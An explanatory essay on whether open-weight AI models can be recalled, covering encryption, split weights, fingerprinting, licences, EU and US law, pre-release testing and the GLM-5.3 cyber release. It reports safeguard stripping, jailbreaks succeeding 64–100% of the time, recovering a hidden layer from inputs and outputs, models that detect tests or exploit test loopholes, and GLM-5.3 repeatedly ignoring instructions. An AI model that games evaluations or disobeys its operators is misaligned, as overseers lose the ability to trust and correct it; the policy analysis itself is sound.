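How much a takedown prevents depends on the harm. Someone who makes a fake nude of a classmate may do it on impulse, with whatever tool comes up first in a search. Taking down the easy tools could prevent a lot of this, even if a patient person can still install something similar at home. Stalkers and people who sell such images have more reason to persist, and will often have saved the files already.

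Cyberattacks fall somewhere in between. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could strip a model's safeguards themselves, but he told Stokel-Walker that it was "not altogether helpful" for Hugging Face to offer everyone models with the safeguards already removed. Taking these versions down would hinder people who can follow instructions but can't modify a model, and they probably far outnumber skilled attackers. It would not hinder a competent criminal group, which can privately make its own version from the official GLM-5.3 weights.

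## Can anyone keep the power to recall weights after release?

A developer can keep the power to recall a model by holding back something that users need to run it, such as a decryption key or part of the weights. But a model released this way is not open-weight, because nobody can run it without the developer. Licences and laws can require known people and companies to stop using or hosting a model, but they do little about copies held by people nobody can identify.

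### What the developer would hold back

Gating is the weakest way to keep control, as Meta found with Llama and Hugging Face with GPT-4chan. A developer who wants more control has to make the file depend on something the developer still controls, or find a way to check on its users.

| Design | How the developer would end use | Is it still an open-weight model? |
|---|---|---|
| Gated download | Stop approving downloads, which leaves existing copies alone | Yes, if anyone can pass the gate |
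| Encrypted weights that run only in approved hardware | Refuse the key, or order the hardware to erase the model | No |
| Weights with a part kept on the developer's server | Switch off the server | No |
| Public weights with some abilities locked | Stop giving out keys, which affects only the locked abilities | Yes, apart from the locked abilities |
| Fixed-term licence with remote checks | Catch unlicensed use and take action against whoever is responsible | Yes in practice, though not on free terms |

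Casper and colleagues likewise don't count split models or models locked to particular hardware as open-weight releases, because users can't run the full model by themselves.

### Encrypted weights and approved hardware

*CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents an encrypted file format for weights that works with the usual software. A model's weights are stored in hundreds of tables (399 in Alibaba's Qwen3-8B), and CryptoTensors encrypts each table with its own key. It then encrypts those keys with a master key, which the owner can keep on a remote server called a key broker. When someone opens the file, the software checks the owner's digital signature and sends details about the machine to the broker. The broker releases the master key only if the machine meets conditions the owner wrote into the file.

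An owner could withdraw such a model by telling the broker to refuse every further request. People could still copy the file, but they couldn't use it without the key. Encryption also slows the model very little once it is running. Zhu and colleagues tested six Qwen3 models. The largest, with 32 billion parameters, took 108 seconds to load instead of 21, but then wrote text about as fast as it did without encryption.

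Once the key arrives, the software puts the decrypted weights in the computer's ordinary memory, where whoever controls the machine can copy them. Zhu and colleagues designed their scheme to stop someone who has the file but no key. It doesn't cover a customer who gets the key legitimately and then saves the decrypted weights, and a single such customer could put an unlocked copy on a file-sharing network.

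Secure hardware closes much of that gap. Some processors keep part of their memory encrypted with keys that the machine's operator never has. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how this works when an Intel processor and Nvidia graphics chips run a model together. The machine produces signed reports on its hardware and software, a step called attestation, and the graphics chip releases its keys only if those reports pass verification. A model's owner could require the same proof before sending the key to the weights, and approve only software that never releases the weights. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports a speed loss of under 7% for a version of Llama with 8 billion parameters and close to zero for one with 70 billion.

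Google already trusts such hardware with Gemini. According to VentureBeat's *Google’s Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026), the cloud company Cirrascale began offering the model in April 2026 on servers that customers can keep in their own buildings. The weights exist only in memory that is erased when the power goes off, and customers can't inspect or extract them. If someone tampers with the server, it shuts down, records the violation and must return to Cirrascale, Dell or Google before anyone can use it again.

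That is close to a recallable copy on someone else's premises, but Cirrascale offers the servers with or without a network connection, and a disconnected server can't receive an order to stop. A bank or a government may well want one that is disconnected. Google would then have to rely on the customer to switch it off, or send somebody to collect it. Cirrascale already swaps such machines by hand when a new version of Gemini comes out.

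*Trustworthy and Controllable Professional Knowledge Utilization in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an explicit recall procedure, though only for adapters. The owner sends a signed order to the protected part of the customer's machine. The machine checks the signature, erases the adapter and returns a signed confirmation. If the machine is online and built to carry out such orders, this is a true recall, and the confirmation is evidence that it worked.

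Tse and colleagues write that nobody has yet demonstrated encryption and hardware controls of this kind at the scale of the most advanced models. Gemini on a certified server may be an exception, if Cirrascale's chief executive is right that customers get the full model, but it is a closed model for a few paying customers. Applying these controls to a model published for everyone is harder, because most people who download weights don't own secure hardware. Casper and colleagues think hardware locking could at best help in niche applications.

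*Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (2024) proposes a "soft" lock, which lets a model run on unapproved machines but makes it slower or less efficient. One method is to store the weights in a 4-bit format that only two widely available hardware platforms supported when the paper came out. This discourages people from moving the model to other machines but gives the owner no way to switch it off. Hobbyists who already convert thousands of models between formats might also get round the lock.

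Developers can also build a lock into the weights themselves. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) presents a model that is useless without an access key, even if someone extracts it from secure hardware. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (2026) applies a similar idea to public releases. It reports training two small models, with 180 million and 650 million parameters, that anyone can download and run. A secret key unlocks more abilities in the same weights, such as an additional language or following instructions.

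This second design is attractive because the public part really is open. A developer could publish a model's general abilities and reserve the dangerous ones for people it trusts. But the design gives developers very little power to recall weights. Nobody can take back the public part, and a leaked key would presumably unlock every copy, including those downloaded years earlier. The models are also tiny by current standards, over a thousand times smaller than Muse Spark Open.

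### Weights with a missing piece

A developer can also publish most of a model and keep one part on its own server. The user's computer does most of the computation but has to contact the server for every token it produces. If the developer switches off the server, every copy stops working immediately.

The published part can give the missing part away, though. At its simplest, each layer of a model takes a list of numbers, x, and multiplies it by a table of weights, W, to get a new list, y:

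y = Wx

Suppose the developer keeps one layer's table of weights, W, on the server. The user's machine sends an input x and receives the output y = Wx, so the user has both x and y. If W has 4,096 columns, 4,096 sufficiently different inputs and their outputs are enough to solve for every weight with ordinary algebra. Each token provides one input, so the user might need only about 3,000 words of text to recover the layer.

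*SLIP* (2024) shows that a naive split fails in this way and offers a remedy. The server hides its results by mixing in random numbers, called masks, and the protocol later cancels the masks so the final answer is still correct. *SLIP* includes a proof that the user can't steal the model from these exchanges, but the server has to do a lot of computation in advance to prepare the masks.

Casper and colleagues warn that attackers can easily reconstruct a small hidden part of a split model, and that researchers don't yet understand how much harder this becomes as the model grows or the developer holds back more of it. Communicating with the server also slows the model down. If each token requires an exchange that takes a twentieth of a second, a 500-token answer takes 25 seconds longer. A user who chose open weights to work offline or to avoid depending on the developer would get neither benefit.

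Homomorphic encryption would avoid the split by letting a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. A developer could publish an encrypted model that only the developer can prepare inputs for, then withdraw it by refusing to prepare any more. This method is far too slow for now. Zhu and colleagues report that one pass through a fully encrypted model of about 100 million parameters takes several minutes, and a language model needs about one pass per token. At three minutes per pass, a 100-token answer would take five hours.

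Other schemes publish the weights in a disguised form meant to run correctly without revealing the originals. In *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) examined a prominent one, TaylorMLP, and found that it did not meet its security goals.

### Expiry dates and hidden marks

A developer could release the complete weights under a time-limited licence. The expiry date doesn't stop the file from working, and anyone who controls the machine can remove a program that checks the clock. So the developer needs a way to find out who is still using the model after that date.

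*Training AI to be Loyal* (2025) describes a scheme based on fingerprints. Before release, the developer trains the model to give an unusual response to each of many secret prompts. Later, someone sends one of these prompts to a service that might be using the model. If the secret response comes back, the service is almost certainly running that model, and the developer can check whether the service's licence is still valid. A host that recognises a fingerprint can train it out of the model, so the developer needs many fingerprints and uses them one at a time.

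Fingerprinting works only on services that outsiders can query, because a person running the model privately never receives the test prompt. *OML* (2024), which compares several ways for owners to keep control of models they distribute, classes fingerprinting as ready to use, but as enforcement after the fact that relies on economic deterrence. Its cryptographic alternative would prevent unauthorised use, but runs far more slowly and isn't ready. A company that earns money from a model may well stop when the model's owner catches it, but somebody using GPT-4chan to harass people isn't avoiding a licence fee and has no contract to lose.

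Developers can also watermark the weights themselves, either by making tiny changes across them or by training the model to show an odd behaviour that identifies it. A watermark that survived conversion would identify altered copies that checksums miss. If each approved person's copy had a different watermark, the developer might be able to tell who leaked the model.

Zhu and colleagues call watermarking "inherently passive" because it may help an owner detect a theft but can't prevent anyone from using the stolen copy. Casper and colleagues cite tests in which watermarks meant to identify a model's output became undetectable after ordinary changes to the model, such as quantisation, further training or merging. Related methods compare the weights of two models to estimate whether one descends from the other, but doing this for a whole platform would take millions of comparisons. Few developers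 seem to be using any of these methods. Casper and colleagues read the documentation for ten of the most downloaded model families of 2025 and found no mention of methods for tracing copies.

### Two licences without an off switch

Meta gave up the legal as well as the practical power to recall Galactica by releasing it under a Creative Commons licence that makes the right to copy and share the model "irrevocable". Meta may stop distributing Galactica at any time, but people who already have permission keep it, and anyone who later receives a copy, even from a stranger, automatically receives the same offer from Meta. People lose their rights if they break the terms, for instance by selling the model, but regain them if they fix the problem within 30 days of discovering it.

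The Stable Diffusion v1 licence, CreativeML Open RAIL-M, looks like a much stronger basis for recall. Its copyright grant is also irrevocable, but the licensor reserves the right to restrict use "remotely or otherwise" and to update the model electronically. Users must also make "reasonable efforts to use the latest version of the Model".

The right to restrict use applies only to people who violate the licence, which bans things like exploiting children and breaking the law. It gives the licensor no grounds to disable a copy that someone uses to generate landscapes. The licensor also can't exercise the right remotely, because a file of weights doesn't connect to a server or receive commands.

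The duty to use the latest version has had little visible effect. Read strictly, it might have required people to try moving to Stable Diffusion 2.0, which many of them rejected. But it is unclear which version is the latest when two companies publish successors, or how much effort is reasonable when the new version makes worse pictures of people.

To enforce a licence against an unknown person with a copy, Meta or Stability AI would have to discover the use, identify the person and sue in a country whose courts would hear the case. Even then, the company might have no copyright to enforce. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) notes that courts haven't settled the question but that weights are unlikely to qualify, because copyright requires a human author and a training process produces the weights. The company could still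 use contract law against someone who had clicked to accept its terms, but a person who got the file by torrent may never have agreed to them.

A licence is more useful against identifiable organisations with legal departments, but even there it can fail. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, point to allegations that people in China put Meta's models to military use, which Meta's licence expressly prohibited. Tse and colleagues also warn that licence restrictions don't reliably survive when people upload derivatives of a model.

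Many popular models don't carry such restrictions. Alibaba releases most of its Qwen models under Apache 2.0, an open-source licence that lets people use the model for any purpose. According to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Alibaba has a separate usage policy for Qwen, but the models' pages don't refer to it, and the licence would often override it.

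### The takedown request against Stable Diffusion 1.5

In October 2022, Stability AI briefly tried to use its legal rights against Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the day Runway published the model. Hugging Face employee julien-c announced in *Legal issue(s)*, a public thread on the model's page, that Stability AI had called the model a leak of its intellectual property and asked for its removal.

Hugging Face left the model up but flagged the page as disputed. It said it was waiting for a formal legal request and asked both companies to explain themselves in public. It also admitted that it knew nothing about any agreement between them, and an outsider couldn't easily tell which of a model's several makers had the right to withdraw it.

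Runway's chief executive replied in the thread that there had been no breach. He described version 1.5 as a continuation of research his company had helped create and publish, and thanked Stability AI for donating the computing power to retrain it. Stability AI's legal team then withdrew the request, apparently the same day, and julien-c closed the thread.

Anyone who received version 1.5 under the Stable Diffusion licence could reasonably rely on it, and people were downloading the file while Runway and Stability AI argued. One commenter claimed that the request could never have succeeded, because version 1.5 was a derivative of earlier Stable Diffusion models and their licence gave everyone an irrevocable right to distribute derivatives. That probably goes too far, because permission to share a derivative isn't a duty to publish one, and the two companies could have had a private agreement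 about the release.

Another commenter correctly predicted the reaction to version 2.0, writing that fewer people would upgrade if Stability AI made future versions harder to use for sexual images.

The request failed because Stability AI dropped it, so it is unclear how Hugging Face would have responded to a formal one, though it might well have complied. Even then, only one page would have been removed, and the dispute was attracting many people who wanted the model.

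### What recall means in European law

The European Union's AI Act defines withdrawal of an AI system as any measure aiming to prevent a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. It defines recall as any measure "aiming to achieve the return to the provider" of a system that deployers already have, or aiming to take it out of service or disable it.

Article 93 extends these ideas to general-purpose AI models, which include most large language models. The European Commission may ask a provider to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it where the Commission considers this necessary and appropriate. A provider that doesn't comply can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these fines apply from 2 August 2026.

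This power is strong for a hosted model, because the provider can disable the model in an afternoon and has a large financial incentive to do so. For an open-weight model, the provider can only delete its own page, publish a warning and write to the hosts it knows about. Because the definition covers measures "aiming" to bring a system back, a provider that did all this could argue that it had carried out a recall, even if thousands of copies were still running.

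The definition also covers only systems held by deployers, and the Act doesn't count people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes as deployers, such as a hobbyist with Stable Diffusion on a home computer. Most people who pass models on probably don't count as providers either. Tse and colleagues explain that someone who modifies a model becomes its provider only when the changes significantly affect its generality, capabilities or systemic risk, which compressing a file or uploading it again wouldn't normally do.

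European officials seem aware of the limits. According to Özcan and colleagues, the EU's voluntary code of practice for these models encourages developers of open-weight ones to focus on safeguards before release, because misuse is so hard to monitor afterwards.

### California's shutdown duty

California's legislature passed a shutdown requirement in SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. Before training a model at a cost of over $100 million, a developer would have had to build the capability to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly.

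The bill defined a full shutdown as ceasing to train the model and to operate all copies and derivatives "controlled by a developer". The shutdown requirement therefore didn't cover copies that other people had downloaded. This exemption was sensible, because a developer can't promise to shut down computers it can't access. Without the exemption, the bill would in effect have banned the release of weights for the largest models.

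SB 1047 would also have required operators of large computing clusters to be able to shut down the machines a customer used to train or run models. In principle this could have stopped downloaded copies, but the requirement would have applied only to customers using enough computing power to train a covered model. Most people who only run an open-weight model use far less.

### Would a ban on released weights work?

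In August 2026, the US government had no power comparable to Article 93. That month, *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) described the Trump administration's new review of advanced models. The review was voluntary, at least in name, and largely secret, and it apparently excluded all open-weight models, whether Chinese or American.

Before the exemption, some US officials had considered restricting American companies' use of Chinese models, according to *Responsibility follows control* by Dries Buytaert, founder of the web publishing system Drupal. More than 230 companies and organisations signed a letter defending open weights. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied supporting a ban and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good, but he also wanted compulsory testing for sufficiently capable models, open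 or closed.

MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, also opposes a general ban. But he argues that a safety review can't be enforced unless the government can ban a model that fails, and that such a ban could work even after the weights are released. People get models from platforms like Hugging Face or run them on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and all of these companies are subject to US law. A banned model would circulate only through illicit channels, which ordinary companies and users wouldn't want to use.

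MacCarthy quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng for the opposing view. "Once weights are published, they are shared globally in minutes," Peng says, so a US ban would stop only legitimate American companies and researchers, while bad actors abroad would download the model anyway. MacCarthy replies that people say the same about gun control, and that governments usefully ban many things that determined criminals can still get.

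MacCarthy and Peng are partly arguing about different people. MacCarthy is surely right that a ban would greatly reduce ordinary use, because few businesses would build a product on an illegal model and most individuals never look for a mirror. A ban could also reduce the number of mirrors, since someone willing to share a controversial file might not risk prosecution for it. Peng is talking about people who intend serious harm, who are the reason for banning a dangerous model.

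MacCarthy goes too far when he says that bad actors would have to use a big platform or a cloud company. People got GPT-4chan by torrent within days of its release. He has a better case with very large models, because NTIA also expected legal measures to work better on models that need a data centre. But better hardware is weakening that case. At the usual two bytes per parameter, the 816 billion parameters of Muse Spark Open take up about 1,630 gigabytes, far more than an ordinary desktop computer can hold in memory. Rounded to 4 bits each, they take up 408 gigabytes, which fits in the 512 gigabytes of the largest Mac Studio. The machine is expensive and might run the model slowly, but its owner wouldn't need a cloud company.

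NTIA also concluded that restrictions work best on models that developers haven't yet widely released. A government that wants to control dangerous weights from American developers would therefore do much better to review them before publication. A ban on released weights matters mainly for models from countries where the US has no say over publication, but these models are also the hardest to suppress. A Chinese developer can keep offering its model on ModelScope, a Chinese sharing platform, even if Hugging Face removes it.

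Buytaert reaches a similar conclusion from the other side of the debate. He would let a government block a release only if the model made catastrophic harm much easier and the block would meaningfully reduce the danger, rather than shift access to another country or distribution channel. In July 2026 he had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model was that dangerous, though he thought one eventually would be.

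MacCarthy proposes cooperating with China to address the problem of foreign hosts. The US and China already work together against child abuse networks and online fraud, and he hoped that talks on AI safety due to begin in September 2026 could produce something similar for dangerous models. He also wants the US to make safety review a condition of selling AI there, which would give foreign developers a reason to take part. That incentive is much weaker for a developer that gives its weights away and earns its money at home than for one that sells access to its models in the US.

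## Can mistakes be caught before the weights are released?

Developers can catch many of a model's faults before they publish its weights, and some now delay releases to look for them. But testers find only the dangers they think to look for, with the methods they have at the time. Other people can then add to a downloaded model's abilities for years. A developer may also find a danger and release the model anyway, as Z.AI did with GLM-5.3 in August 2026.

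Testing before release matters more for open weights than for hosted models because a missed fault does more harm. A company can correct a serious fault in a hosted model within days, but a fault in published weights lasts as long as people use the copies. A company that publishes weights should therefore test more thoroughly and hold back some models it would have hosted. If that proves too cautious, it can still release them later.

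### From GPT-2 to gpt-oss

OpenAI tried an early form of this caution with GPT-2, a language model it announced in February 2019. The company worried that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam, so it first published only the smallest version, with 124 million parameters. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. OpenAI and outside researchers looked for misuse in the meantime, and the company said it had seen no strong evidence of any.

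A staged release lets the developer stop before releasing larger models, but it doesn't let them withdraw those already released. If people had abused the version from May, OpenAI could have withheld the larger ones, but the May version would have stayed in circulation. The method also relies on small models being a good guide to the risks of large ones. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that removing safeguards adds more dangerous ability to larger models, so a small version may seem safe when the full one isn't.

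Other people can also release a replica of a model before its developer releases the original. In August 2019, two researchers from Brown University published their own replica of the full-size GPT-2, more than two months before OpenAI released its version. GPT-2 turned out to be fairly harmless, so the early release mattered little.

OpenAI had not published a language model's weights for six years when it prepared gpt-oss in 2025. It promised to test the model under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for severe risks such as help with biological weapons. On 11 July, chief executive Sam Altman postponed the release for more safety tests and a review of high-risk areas, explaining that weights can't be pulled back once they are out. OpenAI released the model on 5 August.

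Özcan and colleagues, writing during the delay, thought it might set an important precedent for testing open-weight models before release. They also noted that OpenAI was acting voluntarily, under its own rules and without outside oversight.

### Testing the worst version

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can undo the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. A developer who tests the model only with that training intact therefore learns little about what a malicious user could do with the weights.

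In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI researchers tried to measure how capable gpt-oss could become in biology and cybersecurity by training it to be as capable as they could make it. It is unclear how much of this work took place during the 25 days. They let the model use a web browser during its biology training, and trained it in cybersecurity on puzzles like those in hacking contests. They then compared the altered model with o3, a leading closed OpenAI model, and with open-weight rivals.

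The altered gpt-oss did worse than o3, which OpenAI had already placed below its "High" danger level in both fields. OpenAI concluded that the release might increase what open models could do in biology slightly, but not substantially. This helped persuade the company to release the model.

Zhang points to less reassuring results in the same study. On questions about practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting, gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below o3. DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, both open-weight, did about as well, and the best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. These figures support OpenAI's view that one more such model added little, but they are also consistent with all of these models being too capable to publish.

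Marginal risk is the danger a release adds to what is already available. It is worth measuring, but a developer who considers nothing else can allow the total danger to grow substantially over a series of releases. If each new open model is allowed to be 10% more dangerous than the best existing one, the danger can grow by a factor of 1.1^8, or about 2.1, after eight releases. Tse and colleagues also warn about this accumulation and want developers to review it periodically.

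Test results also depend on which attacker the developer has in mind, and Zhang finds that developers often leave this vague. A company that tests what a lone amateur could do in a weekend learns little about what a government laboratory could do in two years. OpenAI's test was much more demanding than most because its researchers had plenty of skill and computing power, but they had only the training methods of 2025.

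Models are also getting harder to test. Tse and colleagues note that advanced models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and that some exploit loopholes in the tests. A good test result may therefore be a poor guide to how a model behaves in real use.

David Krueger, a machine-learning professor at the Canadian research institute Mila, told a parliamentary hearing in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but can't show that it is safe. Zhang reports that in the same month, Anthropic could not confidently rule out Claude Opus 4.6 helping "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic hosts that model, so it can watch for such use and block it. A developer with the same doubt about an open-weight model has to resolve it before release or accept the risk.

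### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A developer can also remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. Tse and colleagues consider this one of the most durable defences, because a user can't reactivate an ability the model never had.

The best-known experiment is *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data without text related to biological threats. They removed that text with automatic filters in stages, so that the slower, more careful checks ran on fewer documents.

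The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material, with up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of related text. The filtered models resisted this attack more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training, and did as well as the unfiltered models on unrelated tasks.

Those are strong results, but the models were small. Muse Spark Open has over 100 times as many parameters, and a filter may not work as well at that size. A filtered model could still use dangerous information when someone put it in the prompt or let the model look it up. OpenAI was therefore right to give its altered gpt-oss a browser, since a real attacker would have one too.

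Bengio, Clare and colleagues, in a November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report*, say that filtering training data may work better against complex abilities, such as helping to develop weapons, than against simple ones, such as writing offensive text. Filtering would probably not have prevented GPT-4chan, because its author added the offensive text himself.

Cybersecurity is harder still because, as Bengio and colleagues point out, strong coding ability is useful for both legitimate work and attacks. A developer can remove much specialised biology from a model without most customers noticing, but removing everything useful to a hacker would make the model a poor programming assistant. Users of Stable Diffusion stayed with version 1.5 when a filter removed too much of what they wanted from a later version.

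According to Tse and colleagues, researchers don't yet know which training material produces which ability. A developer can therefore remove every document that looks dangerous and still be surprised by what the model can do.

### Training a model to resist tampering

Where the dangerous knowledge is also useful, a developer might leave it in the model and try to make the safeguards hard to remove. The usual approach is to repeatedly simulate an attack on the safeguards during training, measure the damage, and adjust the weights so that the safeguards would survive the next attack better.

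A prominent version is TAR, which Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues described in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). In their tests on a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, the safeguards survived hundreds of steps of hostile training, while many earlier safeguards had failed after only a few. TAR also reduced the model's general ability somewhat.

The protection was also fragile. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues re-examined TAR and another defence in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, and found that a defence that had looked durable could fail after small changes to the test. A model trained against one set of attacks may resist mainly those attacks, and outsiders can try others.

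"Unlearning", which tries to erase dangerous knowledge from a finished model, has a similar record. Bengio and colleagues report that further training on fewer than 100 examples can reverse it. Tse and colleagues explain that it tends to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. They mention newer work that keeps selected abilities in separate modules, which the developer can leave out of the release, but so far researchers have shown this only in small models.

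On current evidence, filtering is the better of these defences for biology, but there is no comparable defence for cyberattacks, the area where Z.AI had problems.

### Two weeks for GLM-5.3

Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company had trained the model to find security flaws and now considered it so good at finding and exploiting them that it wanted two more weeks to test and strengthen its controls. Selected security partners got access first. Z.AI acknowledged that it could not control how people changed or used the model after release.

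*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, explains that Z.AI wanted a model that was good at finding security flaws. The company noticed that the model had also become much better at building exploits, the programs that take advantage of those flaws, because the training had unintentionally rewarded that too.

Z.AI published the weights in late August. The reporters Baptista and Chen write that the company said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the training is part of the weights, so people who run their own copy can leave the other systems out.

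A month later, Anthropic published its own tests in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but failed against Anthropic's Claude models with their safeguards on. The study also compared GLM-5.3's abilities with those of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release that spring and had given only to selected defenders.

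*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 produced 50 complete exploits in 410 attempts on known browser flaws, a success rate of about 12%. Mythos Preview produced 56, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance. On 100 tasks that required taking full control of other software, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4% and Mythos Preview in 6%. GLM-5.2, the previous version, scored zero.

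In another exercise, one researcher had GLM-5.3 work on a popular browser for a day and spent less than an hour supervising it. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them in a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. This is more worrying than the scores because nobody has a fix ready for an unknown flaw.

Anthropic competes with Z.AI and sells only hosted models, so it gains if people distrust open weights. But others broadly agree about the model's abilities. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, had already called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. In October the security firm Irregular reported that the model had completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result the firm had seen from an open model (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*,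 2026). It still trailed the leading closed models.

Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, relays the AI researcher Nathan Lambert's point that by 6 October nobody had publicly linked a serious attack to the model, which Lambert thought weakened the case for banning open models. This is some evidence that the release did little harm, but victims often don't know what software an attacker used, and the weights had been out for little more than a month. The hardware requirements also prevent some people from running the model. Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, puts the minimum at 217 gigabytes of memory, which rules out ordinary laptops but not the largest desktop machines or rented servers.

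Defenders also benefited. Z.AI said its models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them high-risk or critical. Axios reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in after safeguards stopped American models from helping. A company that waits too long to release a model also withholds it from defenders.

The two weeks may have helped mainly by giving defenders a head start, since security partners could look for flaws before everyone else had the same tool. The extra time did little to make the weights safe. Z.AI had caught the problem before release but had no reliable way to fix it, so it could only choose whether to publish.

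### Rules for deciding

Several recent proposals try to make that choice less dependent on a company's mood or its competitors.

Özcan and colleagues propose releasing models more openly the safer they are shown to be. Most models could stay fully open. A model that exceeded a danger threshold but had clear scientific value would go only to verified researchers, much as medical databases such as UK Biobank share sensitive records. Others could experiment with it in a sandbox, a controlled environment that does not give them the weights. They accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier. They sensibly leave government safety institutes and specialists in fields like biosecurity to set the thresholds, but this postpones the hardest part of the proposal.

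A more detailed framework, published in November 2026 by Tse and colleagues, including Z.AI staff, sorts models into green, yellow and red zones. A green model must pose an acceptable risk even after someone has maliciously retrained it. A yellow model gets a restricted or staged release, and a red one stays unpublished. Under the framework, developers should set lower danger thresholds for open weights than for hosted models, because they can't rely on monitoring use or blocking accounts to reduce the risk.

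Zhang addresses the tests that such rules would depend on. He wants developers to describe the attacker in advance under six headings: technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Companies' results would then be comparable, and a developer couldn't quietly choose a weak attacker after seeing the scores.

| Proposal | What the developer must establish | What happens to a model that falls short |
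|---|---|---|
| Özcan and colleagues | That openness is safe enough for the model's tier | Verified researchers or sandbox users only |
| Tse and colleagues | That even hostile derivatives pose an acceptable risk | Restricted or staged release, or none |
| Zhang | Which attackers the tests represent | Left to the developer or regulator |

These proposals are fairly compatible, and a developer could follow all of them. The green-zone test is the most valuable because it assesses the model that attackers will have instead of the one the company ships.

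GLM-5.3 fits the framework awkwardly, though. Tse and colleagues present its release as an example of staged access, with full publication only after safety evaluations were complete, but they don't say which zone it belonged in. Anthropic's findings a month after the release make it hard to see how the model could have been in the green zone. A company that helps write the rules and then judges its own model by them may well be sincere, but an outside evaluation would be more convincing.

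The framework also scales some of its precautions to how a model compares with the best closed models. An open model that surpasses them gets the most intensive testing and an outside audit, while one well below them needs only simplified evaluation. This saves effort on harmless models, but if closed models improve quickly, a model with the same dangerous abilities could qualify for lighter precautions a year later. The framework's red lines, which define unacceptable outcomes in absolute terms, would have to prevent that.

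It deliberately leaves out loss of control, which is when an AI system acts against the wishes of the people running it, on the grounds that there is no substantial evidence that open release makes this worse. Leaving it out seems premature. AsiaOne reports that Irregular also found, in separate tests, that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions. Z.AI can't correct that in downloaded copies.

None of these proposals binds a developer who doesn't want to adopt it. Özcan and colleagues point out that in 2025 Anthropic put extra precautions on Claude Opus 4 because it might help with weapons of mass destruction, while DeepSeek published, with few constraints, an updated R1 that did better on general benchmarks. The benchmarks didn't measure weapons knowledge, so the two may not have been equally dangerous, but nobody outside the companies could easily check.

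One company's restraint therefore delays the open release of similar capabilities for only a limited time. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that leading open models matched closed ones released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. A few months can still be valuable. Fasano and colleagues say that defenders with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before a comparable open model arrived.

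### Abilities that appear after release

The main objection to relying on tests before release is that a model's abilities can change after release. Somebody may train it further, connect it to better tools or let it work for longer. A developer could therefore test conscientiously, find nothing alarming and still release a dangerous model.

GLM-5.3 is good evidence for this. Z.AI released its predecessor, GLM-5.2, with open weights on 16 June 2026, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). GLM-5.3 used the same base, and noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes the company's statement that "every gain comes from post-training", the training done after a model's initial training. The public therefore had the raw material for GLM-5.3 two months before Z.AI announced it.

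Cornelißen gives Z.AI's own scores for both models:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding known flaws) | 77.2 | 84.5 |
| ExploitBench (building exploits) | 24.4 | 54.4 |
| ExploitGym, two hours | 29 | 105 |
| ExploitGym, six hours | 39 | 130 |

The ExploitBench scores are higher than Anthropic's 12% on the same benchmark, presumably because they include credit for partial progress, while Anthropic counted only complete exploits. The relevant figure here is the change between the models. Further training multiplied the score by about 2.2. A cautious developer who considered 50 points too dangerous to publish, and somehow knew about this increase in advance, would have had to set the limit for release at about 22, which GLM-5.2 narrowly exceeds.

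The last two rows show that giving GLM-5.2 six hours instead of two raised its score by about a third, without any change to the weights. A patient attacker can continue after a tester has to stop, especially as computing gets cheaper.

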